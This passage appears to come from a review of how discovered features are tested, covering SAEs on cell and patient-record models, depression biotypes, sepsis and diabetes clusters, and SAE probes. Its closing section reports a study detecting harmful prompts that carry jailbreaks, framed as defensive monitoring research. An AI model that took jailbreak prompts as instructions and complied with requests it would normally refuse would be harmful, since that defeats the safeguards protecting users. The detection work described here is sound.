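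Causal classes generally don't match features that experts have names for. A class contains every film with the same effect on the target, however different those films look. If doctors order scans equally often for fluid and for a collapsed lobe, films of both end up in one class, which radiologists have no word for. A class also describes a whole film rather than one property of it. With 14 findings that each shift the probability by a different amount, there could be 16,384 classes, one for every combination, and someone would still have to work out which findings distinguish them. The classes change with the target, and finding them requires data on the target, so the method isn't fully unsupervised.

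### Deciding which actions count

To test a claim about the world, researchers need to know which real actions correspond to an intervention on their variable. In the opening dialogue of *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how easily the answer becomes circular. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until he gets the result she predicted, and she takes this as proof. But she would have rejected any other result, so the experiment could not have shown that she was wrong.

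Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise by separating the causal model from what they call an interpretation, a rule that says which actions count as which interventions. If an action counts as an intervention only when it produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention, then every model that fits the passive observations passes every test. They then prove that the same circular rule follows from four requirements that each sound reasonable:

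1. An action that behaves exactly like an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
2. One action doesn't count as two interventions with different effects.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model rules out doesn't count as an intervention at all.

At least one of the four has to be dropped. One option is to require that every action change only one variable in the model. If an action's results don't fit that description, the model is wrong. Another is to count only the simplest action that has the intended effect on the variable. In a study of smoking, this would exclude participants who take up exercise to make up for the cigarettes. But this option requires a definition of "simplest" that doesn't rely on the model, and Jørgensen and colleagues give an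 example in which the same model passes under one definition and fails under another.

They apply the framework to cholesterol, with the same effects on risk as above (+2 for LDL and −1 for HDL). If LDL and HDL vary independently and by equal amounts, then in passive data, risk rises by half a unit for each unit of total cholesterol. Raising LDL by one unit raises the total by one unit and risk by 2. Under the single-variable rule, this mismatch refutes the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, even if the researchers don't know about LDL. Under the circular rule, a defender can keep the model by saying that the action must have changed something besides total cholesterol.

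Researchers testing the effusion feature should also write down in advance what counts as a valid test. Otherwise, if doctors drain the fluid and the feature stays high, someone defending the feature can blame the drain visible on the film, the patient's position or a little leftover fluid. Any of these explanations may be correct, but the test is circular if people would raise them only when the feature fails to fall. The researchers might require, for example, that a doctor remove at least 500 millilitres with a needle, withdraw the needle, and take a second film within four hours on the same machine and in the same position. They should also state how far they expect the feature to fall.

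Such a test is still needed even when a theorem shows that the latent variables can be recovered. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a method can recover the variables, up to order and scale, from interventions that each change one of them, yet produce a model that fails on an action that wasn't in the training data. For example, a model learned from gene repressions that each affect one latent variable might give wrong predictions for a drug that affects three. Ruling this out requires assumptions about all the actions anyone might take, as well as those in the data.

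A feature can also pass the test and still be uninteresting. A representation that equals 0 for every input meets their definition of a causal representation, because all its predictions come true. There is no single correct causal representation either, since the same system can have valid models at several levels of detail. Choosing one that experts can use requires further criteria.

### Gene repression in two models of the cell

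Cell biologists can carry out thousands of interventions that come close to Woodward's conditions. CRISPRi, a relative of gene editing, represses a chosen gene without cutting the DNA. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) used CRISPRi data to test SAE features from Geneformer and scGPT, two foundation models each trained on about 30 million cells. The input to each model is a list of the genes active in a cell, with information about how active each one is.

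Kendiukhov trained an SAE on every layer of both models. To name a feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was strongest and checked whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with known pathways and other gene sets in five databases. About half of Geneformer's features had at least one match. One was strongest on genes for cell division, for example, and another on genes for copying and repairing DNA.

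He then looked at transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If a feature represents the genes that a factor controls, repressing the factor should change the feature's activity. The test used K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, and covered 100 repressed genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors with known target genes. For each repressed gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity differed clearly from that in untreated cells. He then checked whether the strongest genes of those features included the factor's known targets more often than expected by chance. He had set a goal of at least 30 per cent of factors passing this check.

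| Result | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features that match a known gene set | 52% | 31% |
| Effect of ablating a feature on its own genes, relative to other genes (median) | 2.36 times | 0.98 times |
| Repressed genes that change at least one feature | 92 of 100 | not tested |
| Factors with a target-specific response | 3 of 48 | not tested |
| The same, with an SAE trained on several tissues | 5 of 48 | not tested |

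Repressing a transcription factor's gene nearly always changed some feature, but hardly ever one linked to the factor's own targets. The three cases where it did may be luck, since testing each factor once at the usual 5 per cent level would have produced two or three by chance alone. The SAE trained on several tissues supports this suspicion, because its five successes included none of the original three.

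### What the features do inside the model

The evidence for the features looks much stronger when the intervention is on the model. Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-annotated Geneformer features, one at a time, and measured how the model's predictions changed. For 30 of the 50, the effect on genes in the feature's pathway was more than twice the effect on other genes. The largest ratio was 114.5, mainly because the effect on other genes was close to zero.

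Some of this specificity is built into the test. A feature gets its name from the genes on which it is most active, and ablating it changes the network's activity most at those genes, so one would expect a larger effect there even if the feature had little to do with biology. The scGPT result, a ratio of about 1, is also hard to interpret because Kendiukhov no longer had the real expression levels and gave every gene the same value.

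In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in early layers and recorded which features in later layers changed. He ablated 120 Geneformer features and found 52,116 effects. Some resemble textbook biology. For instance, ablating a DNA repair feature weakened features for the response to DNA damage and for the machinery that separates chromosomes. When the ablated and affected features both had annotations, they shared at least one in 53 per cent of cases.

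The predictions had much less support in real cells. When Kendiukhov compared the predicted effects on individual genes with CRISPRi data, the direction was right 56.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time if increases and decreases were equally common. An arrow from "DNA repair" to "chromosome separation" in the model means that the model uses the first feature to compute the second. It may do so because the two sets of genes are active in the same cells, even if neither process controls the other.

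Kendiukhov also reports that 91 to 95 per cent of the later features affected by ablation were already statistically linked to earlier features, and treats this as validation. But about 90 to 95 per cent of all features in those layers had such links, so a random selection would have given much the same overlap.

### Is the model, the SAE or the test at fault?

Kendiukhov blames the model, Geneformer, which was trained to predict genes in a cell from other genes. This training rewards it for capturing which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so a model can predict well without learning which genes control which. He reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information about different genes. Scores based on attention were worse at identifying regulatory links than simple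 statistics about individual genes.

He also argues that the SAE is not the cause, because the SAE trained on several tissues, with immune, kidney and lung cells added, brought only two more successes. This makes a lack of variety in the training cells a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the SAE, because both SAEs had the same design, number of features and sparsity. At the layer he tested, the original SAE left 18 per cent of the variance in Geneformer's activity unexplained, and information about regulation could be in that remainder. The information could also be spread over many features that each change too little to count as a response.

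The test itself has weaknesses. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the database of targets he used, TRRUST, contains only a fraction of the true relationships. Some of the relationships it does contain may not operate in leukaemia cells. More importantly, he doesn't report how many of the 48 factors would pass the same test on measured gene activity, without any model. If repressing a factor detectably changes its listed targets in only six cases, three successes would be half of what was possible.

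The test might also miss some of what Geneformer has learned. The model could use the fact that a factor controls certain genes to make predictions, without having a feature that rises or falls with the factor's activity. One could check for this by removing the factor from the model's input and seeing whether the predicted changes in other genes match those in real cells where the factor was repressed.

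The model is a plausible explanation, mainly because of how it learned, but Kendiukhov has not ruled out the other two. Two further checks would help to separate them. The first is to run the same test on the measured gene activity. If few factors pass, the test or the database is too weak to be used to judge any model. If many pass, the second check is to train a probe to recognise a repressed factor's targets from Geneformer's full activity, and to try it on factors left out of its training. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the model but the SAE features fail to show it. If it fails, the model becomes a more likely explanation, especially if the same probe can do the task from the measured gene activity.

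## Clinical cases taken through the tests

The effusion feature was easy to reason about because a radiologist can see fluid on a film and a doctor can drain it. Features in published medical research are often harder to check. Two well-documented examples are SAE features from a model of patient records and subtypes of depression from brain scans, neither of which passes all five tests.

### SAE features in patient records

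*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applied SAEs to FlatASCEND, a small model that reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events and predicts the next one. An event might be a prescription for warfarin, or a troponin result in the highest fifth of all results (damaged heart muscle releases troponin into the blood). The records came mainly from INSPECT (19,000 outpatients) and MIMIC-IV (425,000 intensive-care admissions). The SAE has 3,072 directions for the model's 384 dimensions, with 16 active at each event.

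Some features look convincingly clinical. One from MIMIC-IV is most often active on very high troponin results, but also on high white blood cell counts (leukocytosis) and on electrolyte replacement. Sainsbury and colleagues named it "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis". It predicted death better than any other single feature. Another feature is active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators.

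Most features don't recur across training runs, however. The researchers trained SAEs on INSPECT with three seeds and paired their directions using the Hungarian algorithm. At layer 6, only 21 per cent of features reached a similarity of 0.7 in every pair of runs. The researchers note that Paulo and Belrose found 30 per cent in a large language model, and suggest that FlatASCEND's small size and vocabulary explain the difference. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Matching features across three runs is harder than across two, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match.

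Spare capacity may be a better explanation for the disagreement between runs. It also made runs disagree in Song and colleagues' synthetic test. INSPECT has only 220 kinds of event, and at the input layer 46 per cent of features respond to just one kind. If most of the 3,072 features are ever active, that is about 1,400 features, or six for each kind of event. Even at this layer, only 42 per cent of features recurred. The stability figures are all for INSPECT, so they don't show whether the troponin feature, which comes from MIMIC-IV, would recur.

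For the second test, the paper has no frozen or untrained SAE as a baseline. It reports that 92.2 per cent of layer-6 features on INSPECT are coherent, meaning that more than half of a feature's activations come from one category, such as laboratory results, medications or diagnoses. These categories are so broad that a feature that responded to sodium, troponin and cholesterol results would count as coherent. If laboratory results make up most of a record, many random features might count too. Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is a weaker property than representing a single concept.

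### How leakage flattered the SAE

Predicting death allows a more informative comparison. For each patient, the researchers averaged every SAE feature over the events in the record and trained a simple classifier on the averages. They did the same with the 384 numbers in FlatASCEND's internal activity (the "dense" representation) and with plain counts of each kind of event. The table gives the AUROC for each. The eICU data come from intensive care in 208 hospitals.

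| Data | Events used | SAE features | Dense activity | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year, for deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

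With whole records, the SAE features score highest on all three data sets. But a whole record includes the patient's last hours, when doctors may withdraw treatment and order comfort care, and such an order nearly reveals the outcome. With only the first 48 hours of each record, the SAE's lead disappears, and on MIMIC-IV its features do worse than event counts.

Leakage probably helped the SAE most because of the averaging. A comfort-care order may be one event among hundreds, and in the dense average the other events can obscure it. A feature that responds only to such orders averages zero for every patient without one, so a single order still stands out.

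This can't be the whole explanation, because a count of comfort-care orders would stand out just as clearly. Records can also contain a token for death. Sainsbury and colleagues say they left it out of the counts, but they don't mention leaving it out of FlatASCEND's input sequences. If it stayed in, one SAE feature that detected it would be enough to reveal that the patient died.

The same problem affects another of their findings. On whole INSPECT records, the SAE's score for predicting death rose from 0.929 to 0.960 when they allowed 128 active features instead of 16, but its predictions of how long patients stayed in hospital got worse. They take this as evidence that sparse features suit yes-or-no outcomes and dense activity suits quantities. Leakage is at least as good an explanation, since the advantage in predicting death disappears once the last events are removed from the records.

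The gap on eICU at 48 hours is small enough to be chance. The INSPECT result rests on only 41 deaths, and a classifier with 3,072 inputs can easily overfit so few. MIMIC-IV is the clearest case of the SAE losing information. Its features can still be meaningful, but a hospital that chose them for readability would get worse predictions.

### Names and edits in the patient-record model

The names come from the kinds of event on which a feature is most active, and the paper does not report testing them with clinicians. The feature named "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis" is active on troponin results and on white cell results. Because the SAE computes a feature's value at each event, this shows only that either result can activate the feature, not that the patient has both findings, as the name suggests. A patient with an infection and a healthy heart might activate it. Very high troponin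 accounts for only 30 per cent of its activations. To test the name, one could split the patients by both findings, as with the effusions and drains.

The fourth test used warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. Doctors monitor its effect with a blood test called the INR, which rises as clotting slows. In the records that FlatASCEND generates, INR rises more with warfarin than without it, by 0.052 on the study's scale. The researchers set the features for high INR results to zero and generated new records for 200 patients. If the link between warfarin and INR depends on these features, the difference should shrink, making the change negative. As a control, they did the same with 10 to 20 random sets of features.

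| Edit | Change with INR features | Average change with random sets | Range of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, activity replaced by the SAE's reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, reconstruction error restored | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, reconstruction error restored | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, stronger edit | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

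Sainsbury and colleagues report that the INR features had a larger effect than the random average in three of the four conditions, though never significantly. But in one of the three, the first row, removing the INR features strengthened the link with warfarin instead of weakening it. Only the two layer-9 edits had effects that were both larger than the random average and in the expected direction. The effect in the second row has the expected sign, although the researchers describe it as going against expectation. The random sets moved in the opposite direction.

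Comparing each result with the range is more informative than comparing it with the average. The second and fourth results are at the bottom of their ranges, which is mildly encouraging, but with only 10 to 20 random sets, the experiment could hardly have reached statistical significance. The strongest edit also looks too strong. If it is measured on the same scale as the original difference of 0.052, a change of −0.140 would make warfarin appear to lower INR, and even the average random set would roughly cancel the link between them.

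The paper has no test on patients, so the fifth claim is unresolved. Troponin would be a poor target for treatment because removing it from the blood would not repair the heart. Doctors can start or stop warfarin, but the warfarin feature presumably only reflects their decision.

### Four subtypes of depression

Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, used clustering to look for groups with different brain abnormalities among people diagnosed with depression. They used functional MRI scans of people at rest to measure how closely activity in each pair of 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave 33,154 connections per person.

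The clusters came from 220 patients whose depression had persisted despite at least two drugs. The researchers kept just under 180 connections, those most strongly correlated with any of 17 symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of connections and the weighted sum of symptoms that correlate most highly. The first pair of sums was mainly about loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the second about anxiety and insomnia. Both correlations were above 0.9. Clustering the patients by their two connection sums produced four groups, or "biotypes".

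Patients in biotypes 1 and 4 had more anxiety, those in 3 and 4 had more loss of pleasure, and those in 1 and 2 had more fatigue. When 50 patients had a second scan a few weeks later, 90 per cent were assigned to the same biotype as before. Among another 125 patients and 352 healthy people, classifiers based on the biotypes correctly diagnosed 86.2 per cent. This result supports a difference between patients and healthy people, but it doesn't show that the patients fall into four distinct groups.

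The most striking result was that response to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain, varied by biotype. All 124 patients in this part of the study received it for five weeks. Symptom scores fell by more than a quarter in 33 of 40 patients with biotype 1 (82.5 per cent), 25 of 41 with biotype 3 (61.0 per cent), 8 of 27 with biotype 4 (29.6 per cent) and 4 of 16 with biotype 2 (25.0 per cent). A classifier that used connections and biotype predicted who would improve with 89.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.6 per cent for one that used symptoms. Since 70 of the 124 improved, predicting improvement for everybody would have been right 56 per cent of the time. In 30 further patients, the better classifier was again around 90 per cent accurate.

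Drysdale and colleagues called for caution and for replication in an equally large sample from one site. They also described the four biotypes as only one possible solution, because they saw signs of smaller groups within the biotypes in their data.

### Testing the method against chance

*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, even higher than in the original study.

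To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the symptom scores among the patients, which destroys any real link with the scans, and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of connections. They did this 1,999 times. In 64 per cent of the runs, the first correlation was at least as high as the one from the real data. The usual formula would have given a p-value below 0.0001, because it ignores that the connections had already been picked for their correlation with symptoms.

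Shuffled data can produce a correlation of 0.99 because the procedure has 150 connections to weight and only 187 patients to fit. Even with random connections, the best weighted sum would explain on average 150/186, or 81 per cent, of the variance in any one symptom, a correlation of about 0.9. Picking the best 150 connections out of 37,675, and weighting 17 symptoms as well, raises the correlation further. When Dinga and colleagues fitted the weights on nine tenths of the patients and tested them on the rest, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

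They also tested the clusters. A standard index, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them, was highest for three clusters. Some number of clusters always has the highest index, even in data with no real clusters, so they repeatedly drew 187 artificial patients from a single two-dimensional bell curve, clustered them in the same way, and recorded the best index. Compared with these simulations, the real patients' best index was not unusually high (p = 0.45), and neither was a second index (p = 0.19). When they left out just one of the 187 patients and ran the procedure again, other patients moved between clusters.

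These results undermine the method more than they disprove the biotypes. The Dutch patients had milder illness than the original ones (30 per cent were not depressed when scanned), filled in a different questionnaire, and were scanned at four sites. Because the two connection sums turned out to be noise, clustering the patients by them could not have revealed real groups even if such groups existed. Dinga and colleagues also acknowledge a check in the original study, in which 92 held-out patients, assigned to biotypes by their scans alone, had symptoms like those of the original groups. They consider this indirect evidence of a link between connections and symptoms, but not of separate groups. The original study never tested its clusters against a distribution that had no clusters.

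Logan Grosenick and others from the original team replied by reanalysing their 220 patients with a penalty on large weights. The penalty raised the typical correlation in held-out patients from about 0 to 0.85, so the original version, without the penalty, did not generalise even in the original data. They argued that such methods can find stable patterns but are sensitive to data quality, preprocessing and differences between patients. The 0.85 is reliable only if the researchers picked the connections again for each training set, because picking them from all 220 patients lets the held-out patients influence the result. Even a strong, stable link between connections and symptoms could be continuous, with no gaps between groups.

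Later studies have not agreed on four groups. Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three in 67 patients. HMP Global Learning Network's *Functional MRI analysis uncovers two neurophysiological subtypes MDD* describes a study of 1,148 patients that found two. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six in 801 patients, using circuits chosen in advance from a theory of what goes wrong in the brain. These studies used different measurements and methods, which could explain why their numbers differ. We would also expect different numbers if patients vary continuously and each method divides them in its own way.

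### What the response to stimulation shows

To be useful, a biotype only has to identify patients who would benefit more from one treatment than from another, and nobody needs to change it. The stimulation results don't establish this, because every patient received stimulation. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with biotype 1 and 25 per cent of those with biotype 2 would have improved after sham stimulation, with the coil switched off. The results would then look almost the same, even though stimulation did nothing. Biotype would predict who improves without helping a doctor choose a treatment.

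Randomly assigning patients within each biotype to real or sham stimulation would separate these possibilities. Dinga and colleagues did not study stimulation, so their failure to find clusters doesn't refute the stimulation result. They argue that, if it holds, the continuous connection sums would be a better guide than the biotypes. With biotypes, a slight change in a patient's scan could move the patient across a boundary and cut the predicted chance of improvement from 80 to 20 per cent.

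| Test | SAE features in patient records | Depression biotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recur? | 21% of features, across three seeds | 90% of patients keep their biotype on a second scan, but in new data the clusters change when one patient is left out |
| Does it beat chance? | No frozen baseline; worse than event counts for predicting death on MIMIC-IV | Not in new data: p = 0.45 against data with no clusters |
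| Does the name hold? | Plausible names, not tested with clinicians | Symptom profiles similar in 92 held-out patients |
| Does changing it change the model? | No significant difference from random features | Does not apply, because there is no network to edit |
| Does it matter for treatment? | Not tested | Response to stimulation differs between biotypes, but without a sham group |

### Four kinds of sepsis

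The diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also covers patients who may have little in common. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, clustered 20,189 patients using 29 routine measurements and found four phenotypes. Alpha patients had the fewest abnormal results, beta patients were older and often had kidney problems, gamma patients had more inflammation and lung trouble, and delta patients had more liver trouble and septic shock. According to the review *The Omics Complexity in Sepsis*, 5 per cent of alpha patients, 13 per cent of beta patients, 24 per cent of gamma patients and 40 per cent of delta patients died within 28 days.

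Recognisable names are better justified for these groups than for most SAE features, because doctors already use every measurement used to form them. The differences in mortality are less informative, because dividing patients into four groups on a single severity scale would also produce very different death rates.

Checking phenotypes in new patients can provide weaker evidence than it seems to. In *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes*, Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) assigned each of 549 new patients to whichever of the four phenotypes had the nearest published centre. About 27 per cent were alpha and 25 per cent beta. This shows that the method works on records collected as patients arrive, and allows researchers to compare the groups' blood markers. But the method has to put every patient in one of the four groups, so it can't show that the groups are separate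 or that there are four of them.

Patients may not stay in one group long enough for it to guide treatment either. *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation* derived a different set of four phenotypes and found that 48 per cent of patients changed group within six hours of arriving in the emergency department. Some of these patients may have changed group because their illness changed. Even so, membership that changes this quickly can help a doctor choose a treatment only if the choice and its effects come just as quickly. Researchers also continue to propose new groupings, including one based on k-means and 25 measurements in *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, September 2026).

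### Clusters of diabetes and simpler predictors

The diabetes clusters recur more consistently than the other subgroups. *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues, 2018) divided 8,980 newly diagnosed Swedish patients into five groups. One group is everyone with a particular antibody that is a sign of autoimmune diabetes. K-means produced the other four from age at diagnosis, body mass index, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. These four are severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes. Kidney disease was especially common in the severe insulin-resistant group.

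In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) repeated the clustering on patients from ADOPT, a drug trial with 4,351 participants, and got similar groups. They point out that this is unsurprising, because the measurements are probably correlated in much the same way in most patients with diabetes, so a method that always makes four groups will tend to divide them similarly. But the boundaries moved, and only 58 per cent of the ADOPT patients stayed in the same cluster when they were assigned using the Swedish cluster centres instead of the new ones. So even when similar groups appear in different populations, a patient's label can depend on which population's centres are used.

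They then asked whether the clusters predicted outcomes better than ordinary measurements.

| Outcome in ADOPT | Measure | Clusters | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening blood sugar | Variance explained | 8% | 9% (age at diagnosis) |
| New chronic kidney disease | Chance of ranking two patients correctly | 58% | 90% (kidney function at the start) |
| Blood sugar on each drug | Variance explained | 15 to 20% | 32 to 35% (sex, age, body mass index and HbA1c) |

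The kidney comparison is somewhat unfair to the clusters because Dennis and colleagues counted kidney disease as new when kidney function fell below a fixed level, so a patient who started just above that level needed only a small decline to be counted. But the clusters also did not differ in relative decline in kidney function, a measure that doesn't have this problem. The Swedish result may differ partly because that study did not exclude patients with existing kidney disease.

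Splitting patients into clusters discards information. When four groups summarise five measurements, two patients in the same group can differ widely in age or weight and still get the same prediction. Groups based on simple measurements aren't necessarily good either. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review of 51 studies, found many simple ways of dividing patients and no replications of any of them. Using the measurements as continuous predictors, without dividing the patients, did well in the comparison by Dennis and colleagues.

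### Letting the subgroup choose the treatment

The most direct test of clinical use would randomly assign patients to treatment chosen either by subgroup or in the usual way. A third arm, with treatment chosen by a simple model, would show whether the clustering added anything. Dennis and colleagues came close to this design with data from existing trials.

ADOPT randomly assigned each patient to one of three drugs, so differences in outcomes between the drugs within a cluster reflect the drugs rather than doctors' choices. Patients with insulin-resistant diabetes did best on a thiazolidinedione, and those with age-related diabetes did best on a sulfonylurea. The clusters therefore predicted differences in treatment effects, which the depression study could not show.

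The researchers turned these results into a rule for choosing a drug, and built a second rule from sex, age, body mass index and HbA1c. They tested both on RECORD, another randomised trial, by comparing patients who happened to receive a recommended drug with those who did not. Patients on a recommended drug had an HbA1c 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years under the cluster rule, and 3.9 mmol/mol lower under the rule based on simple measurements. For comparison, the rules treated two drugs as equally good if their predicted results differed by no more than 3 mmol/mol.

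This is good evidence against relying on the clusters, but the comparison isn't fully randomised. Under the rule, some clusters have two recommended drugs and others have only one, so patients in the two-drug clusters are more likely to end up in the group on a recommended drug. The trials tested older drugs, and the clusters might be more useful for choosing among newer ones.

In sepsis, *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* reanalysed a trial that compared usual care with a fixed protocol of early treatment. The researchers divided 543 patients into two groups using measurements taken before randomisation. In the smaller group, 58 per cent of patients died on the protocol and 23 per cent with usual care, while the protocol did no such harm in the larger group. A doctor who could identify patients in the smaller group would avoid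 the protocol for them. But that group had only 66 patients, about 33 on each treatment, so the 35-point difference is uncertain by more than 20 points either way. The p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.05, and the researchers defined the groups after the trial. The two groups also differ from the phenotypes of Seymour and colleagues.

*Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, the protocol for a trial of a treatment bundle to be given within an hour, plans to compare the bundle's effect across the four phenotypes. It names gamma and delta in advance as the ones likely to benefit more, so the researchers can't pick the most favourable groups afterwards. Doctors will not use the phenotypes to decide who gets the bundle, however, and the measurements that define them can come from any time in the first 24 hours. Treatment may already have changed some of these measurements,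 and a doctor who has to act within an hour could not wait for them. To use the phenotype in that decision, the doctor would need to identify it at the bedside from the first results. The 2026 review *The role of hemoadsorption in septic shock* cites the PHIND study as evidence that hospitals can identify one high-inflammation phenotype in real time. That makes a trial of phenotype-guided treatment practical, but patients would do better only if the treatment's effects differ between groups.

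## Choosing between discovered features and expert-defined ones

In the diabetes trials, ordinary measurements such as age and kidney function predicted outcomes better than the clusters did. A hospital that wants to detect effusions can also use an expert definition, because radiologists already know what an effusion is. At 15 seconds per film, a radiologist can label 200 films in 50 minutes, and a programmer can then train a probe on the labels. Finding an effusion feature in an SAE's dictionary and testing its name would take longer and would also require a radiologist.

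This approach fails when nobody knows what to label. Suppose the hospital's pneumonia classifier misclassifies some films and nobody can see why. The cause might be the exposure, a pacemaker or a pattern of grey that has no name. An SAE can supply candidates, which someone then has to test.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference explains why SAEs have done well in some studies and badly in others. In detection and steering, the user names a concept at the start, and simpler methods usually beat SAEs. SAEs have done better in tasks where the concept is the result, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. A familiar concept can still count as "unknown" in this sense, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts clicks.

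They suggest that a probe trained on the original activity has an advantage because an SAE's reconstruction of that activity contains less information, and that SAEs are less useful for steering because a user can ask the model for the concept directly. But neither a probe nor an instruction produces a list of concepts that nobody has specified.

An unreliable feature also does less harm in discovery than in detection, where it gives wrong answers. Once a feature has suggested a concept, someone can annotate the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature, so the harm is some wasted effort.

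This protects against false leads but not omissions. Most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried on synthetic data missed more than 90% of the true features, so finding nothing of interest in a dictionary doesn't show that there was nothing to find. The division isn't strict either. Steering with well-chosen features has come close to matching fine-tuning, and Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge increasingly positive results on known concepts. Some of their evidence for discovery also comes from a method they developed themselves.

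### SAE probes on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests on known concepts. They compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Each probe predicted the answer from Gemma-2-9B's activity at the last token of the text. The ordinary probes used logistic regression and four other standard methods. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and ran logistic regression on those.

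The researchers compared two simulated users, one with SAE probes among the available methods and one without. Each user tried every available method on validation data, kept the best and scored only that one on test data, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have overstated the SAE's performance. With up to 1,024 training examples, the user with SAE probes chose one in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average test score.

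SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs had seemed more likely to help with such poor data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong.

They also tried eight tasks in which the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, and SAE probes often did worse on these too. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The drop occurred because the feature was not active on the French phrase, so its description was correct only for English.

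An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. They then improved how the ordinary probes used the whole text by having them learn how much weight to give each token.

| SAE probes use | Ordinary probes use | Tasks where the SAE probe wins |
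|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, whichever validates better | Last token or learned weighting, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the ordinary probes had the same opportunity. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs vanished whenever the team tried hard to find a strong alternative.

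The same thing happened when they used SAEs to look for faults in data. In a collection of human and machine-written texts, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. It led the researchers to notice that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary probe also revealed this flaw when they ran it over millions of tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had descriptions, and it can separate several cues that a single probe would combine.

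### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) chose a task of more practical importance, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They hoped that a few SAE features would capture the harmful purpose itself, while an ordinary probe would also pick up accidental cues and fail on the new prompts.

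The ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

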